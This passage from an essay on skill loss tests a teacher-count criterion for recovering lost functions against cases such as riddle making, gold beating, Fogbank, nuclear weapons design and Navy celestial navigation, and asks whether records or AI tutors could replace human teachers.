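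The aim is to distinguish a fallback that people have rehearsed from one that exists only in a manual. The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence is thin. The proposal's example is an imaginary exercise on a distillation column, in which operators expect to regain control within half an hour but take considerably longer. Nobody has yet shown that plants that pass such a drill handle real failures better.

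The drill also requires fewer crews than permanent manual operation. Three crews can cover the nine eight-hour shifts in 72 hours, but running the plant by hand all year takes at least four, and usually five once holidays and illness are included. A plant with three competent crews could therefore pass the drill every year and still be unable to take the function back for good, so it should report its recovery time as well as its drill results.

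Drills have one advantage over a headcount because they also provide practice. If a plant picks the crews at random and puts a trainee in each one, newcomers get some of the unaided work they would otherwise never get.

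## Checking the criterion against skills that were lost or recovered

The recovery formula depends on how many people can still teach a skill, so it can be tested against a few skills that nearly disappeared. If someone can still teach a skill, others should be able to recover it within a few training cycles. If nobody can, recovery should be slow, expensive or impossible.

### Riddles and gold leaf

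A riddle is a coarse sieve that gardeners use to remove stones from soil. By 2009 Mike Turnock, of Whaley Bridge in Derbyshire, was the last person in Britain weaving them by hand. Wood (2009), in *Last sievemaker in the Guardian*, recalled that a year earlier it had looked certain that nobody would take over from Turnock. The Traditional Crafts Blog (2010) wrote of a "potential bright future" for the craft, but Bertram (2017) classed it as extinct.

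Steve Overthrow, a keen woodturner from Somerset, read about the extinction in a newsletter that June. According to Homo Faber, an online guide to craftspeople, he had made the tools he needed by 2018 and opened his business in 2019. Turnock came out of retirement to teach him. Colin Davies, a cockle fisherman from Swansea, also took up the craft after seeing a television report about the list. In 2019 riddle making became the first craft that the Heritage Crafts Association moved from extinct to critically endangered.

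The craft went unpractised for at most about eight years, and recovery took about two. In 2017 at least one person could still teach it, although the number of working makers was zero, which on its own suggests a permanent loss. Under the recovery formula, one teacher is enough to produce a second maker in one training cycle. Since the country needs only a few riddle makers, the formula would have predicted roughly what happened.

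Turnock may have mattered less than this suggests, because the revival began without a teacher. *Sieves and riddles*, in Gardens Illustrated, says the two men met because Turnock's sister saw an online post about sieves that Overthrow was already making. Turnock certainly improved the revival by teaching him about grades of wire and how to make the tool that tightens the mesh after weaving, things Overthrow says he "couldn't possibly have researched".

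Gold beating, the hammering of gold into leaf so thin that it breaks when touched, was also on the 2017 list of extinct crafts. Countryfile's *Britain's vanishing crafts* reports that it is still on the latest list. BBC News' *Heritage Crafts* attributes its decline to cheaper imports, mostly from China.

Yet the knowledge has survived. *Once a gold beater always a gold beater*, a notice on the website of the British company Wrights of Lymm, describes a demonstration that its managing director, Clive Stonehouse, gave to gold beaters in Schwabach, Germany, drawing on nearly 40 years of experience. The company's own account is weak evidence of how well he performed, but he could presumably teach a beginner. France has one workshop left, according to The Connexion's *Gold-beaters*, and an apprenticeship there is the only way into the trade. *The ancient craft of gold beating* (Nicholson, 1979)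 also cites descriptions by the medieval writers Theophilus and Cennini.

By the criterion, Britain could therefore have recovered gold beating, but it hasn't. This doesn't refute the criterion, which covers only whether people could resume a task, not whether they will. Two people thought riddles were worth making, while imported gold leaf is cheap enough that few people have a reason to make it in Britain. But the craft can be recovered only while people who could teach it are alive, so a country that waits thirty years to decide may no longer be able to recover it.

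### Extinct or extirpated

These crafts also show that "extinct" can be the wrong word. Ron MacDonald, the last maker of paper moulds in the UK, had passed on his skills, but his main student, Serge Pirard, lives and works in Belgium. The MERL notes that workers in India and Pakistan make the cricket balls stamped "Made in England". In both cases the UK had no practitioners when the list came out, but someone who wanted to learn could have gone abroad.

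The 2025 edition calls this category "extirpated (locally extinct)". Ecologists use "extirpated" for a species that has vanished from one area but survives elsewhere. Heritage Crafts did not explain the change in its announcement, but the new word fits these crafts better. A count of zero practitioners in one country is a false alarm if the people who need the skill can reach a teacher in another.

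Foreign teachers are less dependable than teachers at home. According to the Heritage Crafts Association, Switzerland has its own shortage of traditional watchmakers, and employers abroad sometimes recruit British ones, so a British workshop could hardly rely on borrowing Swiss teachers. Several countries can also count the same foreign teachers, as banks do with shared contractors. If ten countries each stop training gold beaters because France still has a workshop, the skill could disappear everywhere.

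### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead on American submarine missiles. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, needed a new supply to refurbish them. By then nobody had made the material for at least ten years, and probably nearer twenty. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that the NNSA's workforce tried for several years but failed to match the batches from the 1970s and 1980s.

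The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and that the NNSA spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed* adds that the government built a new facility in Tennessee to make the material, and failed to find a substitute. The Navy had planned to start replacing its old warheads in April 2008 but was delayed until April 2009, and had to replace ageing parts in them in the meantime.

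The delay was probably at least a year. In 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, wrote that the NNSA had apparently not yet delivered any refurbished warheads to the Navy. But it thought the Los Angeles Times had drawn conclusions about the technical health of the nuclear complex that the evidence didn't support. GAO also blamed management, because the NNSA had a plan for dealing with the risk but didn't carry it out. Forgetting how to make Fogbank made the job hard, but poor planning caused some of the delay.

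The criterion's prediction would have depended on whether any of the original makers could still teach. If some could, it would have predicted recovery, probably within one training cycle. If none could, the formula would have given an infinite recovery time, which would have been wrong because the NNSA did make Fogbank again. People can rediscover a skill without a teacher, and a government that badly wants a warhead can pay for years of failed attempts, though a bank or a village workshop usually can't.

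The NNSA also had an advantage that a count of people leaves out. It knew what correct Fogbank was like, so its staff could tell that their new batches were wrong and try again. An organisation that keeps good samples of its past work, and the measurements that define them, still has its performance standard even if it has lost everyone who could meet it. Without that standard, it might not notice that it had failed.

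### Could weapons designers forget how to design?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied how nuclear weapons developed and spread, drawing in part on designers' recollections. They argue that designers rely on tacit knowledge as well as on equations and diagrams. If design stops and nobody trains a new generation, the weapons will therefore have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". A country that wanted them back would have to do something closer to inventing them again than to copying them.

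In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi illustrate how much of the work of building an atomic bomb lies outside the physics. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him against joining Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bomb, because the task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

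The argument is qualified because anyone who started again would have the published physics and would know that the weapons work, so it concerns how long rebuilding would take and how much it would cost. It fits the distinction between a skill that is slow to recover and one that is gone. Nobody has tested it, since no country has let all its designers go and then tried to rebuild.

The American government has worried about its nuclear weapons staff for decades. At Congress's request, the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), often called the Chiles Commission, reported on how to recruit and keep these workers. The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) described growing deficiencies in the factories and laboratories and "deep morale and personnel problems".

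The headcount at the time looked better than these warnings imply. GAO counted about 10,200 critically skilled workers in the 2003 financial year, about 37% of them older than 51. The average retirement age was 60, so about 3,800 people would reach it within about ten years. Even if the laboratories and factories had hired nobody, about 6,400 would have remained. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) concluded that the contractors' efforts to recruit and keep staff were "generally effective". Two and a half years later, the NNSA missed its first W76 deadline because it couldn't make Fogbank.

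GAO's conclusion may have been right about the workforce as a whole, but a total of 10,200 skilled people across eight sites doesn't show whether any of them knows how to make a particular material. It would have been more useful to list the materials and parts a refurbishment needs and count the people who could make each one.

The definition of the function matters just as much for designers. General Kevin Chilton, then head of the command responsible for American nuclear forces, said that the people able to make and test warheads had nearly all retired, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let's Get On With It*. He was arguing for new production of at least 50 warheads a year, so he had a reason to make the situation sound urgent. But he and GAO could both be right, because maintaining existing warheads is a different job from designing a new one and proving it works.

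The United States stopped nuclear explosive tests in 1992. A designer who was 30 then turned 60 in 2022, so the designers who have seen one of their own designs work are now close to retirement or past it. Gusterson (2005) describes how those who stayed tried to train successors by simulating tests of devices that nobody could set off. Even changing the glue in an old weapon could worry a design team, because they couldn't be sure the weapon would still work.

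This makes weapons design very hard to judge by the criterion. The United States has thousands of people to draw on if the function is keeping old warheads reliable, but if it is designing a new warhead to the standard of the 1980s, the number who have demonstrated the skill is falling towards zero. Younger designers can't show that they have it, because the test that would prove it no longer takes place. They may be just as good as their predecessors, but nobody can check, which is a worse position than Fogbank's makers were in.

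Some people would welcome the loss of nuclear weapons skills. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several things that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons. The same headcount measurements apply whether the aim is to keep a function or to get rid of it.

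### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy stopped and later resumed training in celestial navigation, which means working out a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant. The Naval Academy dropped its full course in the late 1990s. Arneson (2015), in *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation*, says that the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching it in 2000. According to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*, all training ended in 2006 and resumed for ship navigators in 2011.

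In 2015 the Naval Academy brought back brief lessons in celestial navigation. Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) gives the threat of cyberattacks as the reason, because a sextant still works if someone disables the ship's computers or satellite positioning.

The criterion would have predicted an easy recovery. A student who took the full course at 21 in 1997 was 39 in 2015, so many serving officers must once have learned the skill, though they may have been rusty. GPS World's *Naval Academy brings back celestial navigation courses* notes that the Coast Guard Academy had also ended its course but still taught some of the theory, and that its cadets used sextants aboard a tall ship. Textbooks and star tables were easy to find. The Navy as a whole had gone without any training for about five years, far less than a working lifetime.

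But the Navy recovered the teaching, which is different from recovering the function. The Academy's new training was a three-hour course on the basics, according to Benton Institute's *Cybersecurity fears are making US sailors learn to navigate by the stars*. Casner's 16 airline pilots had all once learned to navigate with beacons and charts, far more thoroughly than anyone can learn the sextant in three hours, yet 15 of them made mistakes when they had to do it. It seems unlikely that many midshipmen met a useful standard after the course, though later practice could build on it.

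Whether a function can still be taken back also depends on how long people can wait for it. If an enemy jams the satellite signals, a ship in the middle of an ocean needs its position that day, so the Navy needs at least one competent navigator already aboard each ship. It could have enough teachers to restore the skill across the fleet within a few years and still have hundreds of ships that couldn't find their position without satellites tomorrow. To find out how well its ships would manage, it would have to switch off satellite positioning on randomly chosen ships and record how many miles the crews' estimates were off.

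### Where a headcount goes wrong

The table compares two ways of judging each case. One counts only the people currently doing the work, and the other counts everyone who could teach it, including retirees and people abroad.

| Function | Counting people at work | Counting possible teachers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddle making in the UK | Lost | Recoverable | Back in about two years |
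| Gold beating in the UK | Lost | Recoverable | No revival, little demand |
| Fogbank | Lost | Depends on the retired makers | Made again, at least a year late |
| Nuclear weapons design | Safe | Safe for upkeep, doubtful for new designs | Nobody has had to rebuild it |
| Celestial navigation in the Navy | Recoverable | Easily recoverable | Basic teaching resumed |

Counting teachers works better than counting working practitioners, mainly because it avoids false alarms. But the number of teachers can still look healthy after the function has been lost.

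Counting everyone who has had some training can mislead when several specialists used to share the work. Victorian pubs often had ornate signs painted in reverse on the back of the glass, and cities once had teams of makers who could each specialise in cutting, etching, gilding or silvering. Today, anyone working at the highest level has to master all four. In 2019 the Heritage Crafts Association reported that David Adrian Smith of Torquay had taught more than 300 students but was still the only person able to teach the whole craft. The relevant count was therefore the number of people who could teach all of it, not the number who had taken a course. Heritage Crafts has since listed the craft as resurgent, so its prospects have improved, but the listing doesn't show whether anyone else can now teach all of it.

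The missing skill can also belong to a supplier. Fewer than twenty people in the UK made watches professionally in 2019, and they could not make every component, because no British business was still making springs or watch jewels commercially. Britain therefore had nearly twenty practitioners if the function is making watches with imported parts, but none if it is making a whole watch without imports.

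A supplier can disappear for reasons unrelated to skill. English Antique Glass, the only British company making the mouth-blown flat glass that stained glass restorers use, had to leave its Birmingham premises because of redevelopment, according to FE Week's *A break with tradition*. The charity Heritage Crafts classed the making of this glass as extinct in 2023 and is now supporting the glassblower Elliot Walker's attempt to revive it.

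Organisations can avoid this error by tracing a function back through its parts and asking, for each one, who could do the work if the present person or supplier stopped tomorrow. For a COBOL system, the parts would include the programmers, the people who run the mainframe and the firm that maintains it. This takes longer than counting job titles, and it won't find a step that nobody knows is important, as may have happened with Fogbank. The only way to find such a step is to have someone do the whole job from start to finish and see whether the result works.

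### Could records or machines do the teaching?

The criterion assumes that people learn skills from other people. If films, manuals, simulators or AI tutors could teach as well as a master, the death of the last teacher would matter much less, and a lost skill could always be recovered.

There is decent evidence for this. Smith trained as an apprentice in the 1980s, but he also studied old signs and books and travelled to the United States, and he revived techniques that had died out in the UK. Overthrow was making sieves before he met Turnock. The physicists at Los Alamos worked out how to build a bomb that nobody had built before. AI coaching can also work. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reported large gains in a trial where AI helped people practise empathic communication.

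An AI tutor could be better than a master in some respects. Software that finds adenomas could show a trainee thousands of recorded examinations and point out every growth she missed, at any hour and without taking a doctor away from patients. It would also remain available after human teachers retire. In the recovery formula, such a tutor removes the limit on how many trainees each teacher can take. If it needs no human help, recovery becomes possible even with no teachers left.

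Rebuilding a workforce of 600 endoscopists would take 67 human teachers eight years. Perfect tutors would cut that to four years, the length of the training, provided there are enough recruits and enough patients to practise on. But if patients can wait only two years, the country still needs doctors who are already competent, unless the tutors also shorten the training.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". An expert who is still alive can record such knowledge in a manual if it can be put into words. Otherwise, a learner needs a teacher or enough time to rediscover it.

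The Heritage Crafts Association makes the stronger claim that craft skills are often too subtle for words or film and survive only through continued practice and one-to-one teaching. This may be true of the feel of hammering gold. But the best-documented example in these cases is knowledge that could probably be recorded. Turnock's advice about grades of wire would probably fit on a sheet of paper, and a drawing could show how to make his tightening tool.

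The riddle case is therefore a reason to be wary of records, even though the knowledge was easy to record. Wood had photographed Turnock's workshop and described the main steps, from sawing beech into strips to fitting the mesh, and the Guardian had planned a slide show of the whole process, but Overthrow still needed Turnock. People who make records tend to leave out what the expert finds too obvious to mention, and they don't notice the omission because the expert is there to answer questions.

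An organisation can test its records while it still has experts by giving a newcomer only the manuals, films or tutor and seeing whether the newcomer reaches the performance standard without the experts' help. Each point where the newcomer gets stuck shows something to add to the records. If several newcomers succeed without help, the organisation has good grounds to count its records as a teacher.

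Old records also become harder to use. Gusterson describes weapons scientists trying to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades, and to convert old computer programs for new machines. Using the data took physicists who understood how the measurements had been made. Simulators have a related problem, because someone has to check them against reality. Airline simulators are reliable partly because real aircraft fly every day and can be compared with them. Once a function has stopped, that comparison is no longer possible, and trainees can go on learning a simulator's mistake for years.

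The other problem with AI tutors depends on why people want the function back. If the automated system has become too expensive, a tutor from the same company may be a good way to train replacements, as long as the company will sell it. If the system has failed, the tutor may have failed with it. If people no longer trust the system, they can hardly rely on it to teach them. For example, if colonoscopy software consistently misses one kind of flat growth, doctors who learned from it would probably miss the same kind, and an exam that used the software's answers would not reveal the error.

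A health service could keep a copy of the tutor that runs without the company's servers, buy the tutor from a different supplier than the one that runs its screening, and test trainees on cases where surgery or a laboratory has confirmed the answer. With these precautions, AI tutors could plausibly replace some teachers. They don't yet justify letting the last human experts go, because nobody has shown that a tutor can rebuild a whole profession that has lost them, and keeping a few experts is a small burden compared with finding out that it can't. If someone shows that it can, the minimum number of human teachers should fall.

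### How the cases get chosen

Famous cases are a poor sample of lost skills. The Guardian wrote about riddle making when only one maker was left, and Gardens Illustrated wrote about it after the revival. Fogbank made the news as a nuclear weapons blunder, and celestial navigation probably did because sailors using sextants in the age of satellites make a good story. Skills that people failed to recover, and then learned to live without, attract less attention. All the successful recoveries here also had a willing teacher or a government budget. None of these cases is an essential function that people urgently wanted and could never get back, so they give little evidence on whether the criterion puts the point of no return in the right place.

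The Red List is a better sample, because its compilers classify crafts before anyone knows what will happen to them. The 2017, 2019, 2023 and 2025 editions listed six crafts as extinct, and by 2025 only riddle making had left the category. That recovery rate of one in six is much lower than the headlines suggest, although with so few cases the true rate could be from under 1% to over 60%. The sample also mixes crafts that nobody could revive with crafts, like gold beating, that nobody tried hard enough to revive. It leaves out crafts that died out more than a generation ago.

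The same lists can test whether the warnings were accurate. Of the 17 crafts that Bertram classed as critically endangered in 2017, none was extinct eight years later. The warnings may have been too pessimistic, eight years may be too short a test, or the warnings may have worked. Heritage Crafts has funded 79 projects to help endangered crafts since 2019. But two crafts without their own entries in 2017, paper mould making and mouth-blown flat glass, did die out in the UK after Bertram's research. Like paper moulds, flat glass supplied a larger craft that Bertram had classed as viable, in this case stained glass.
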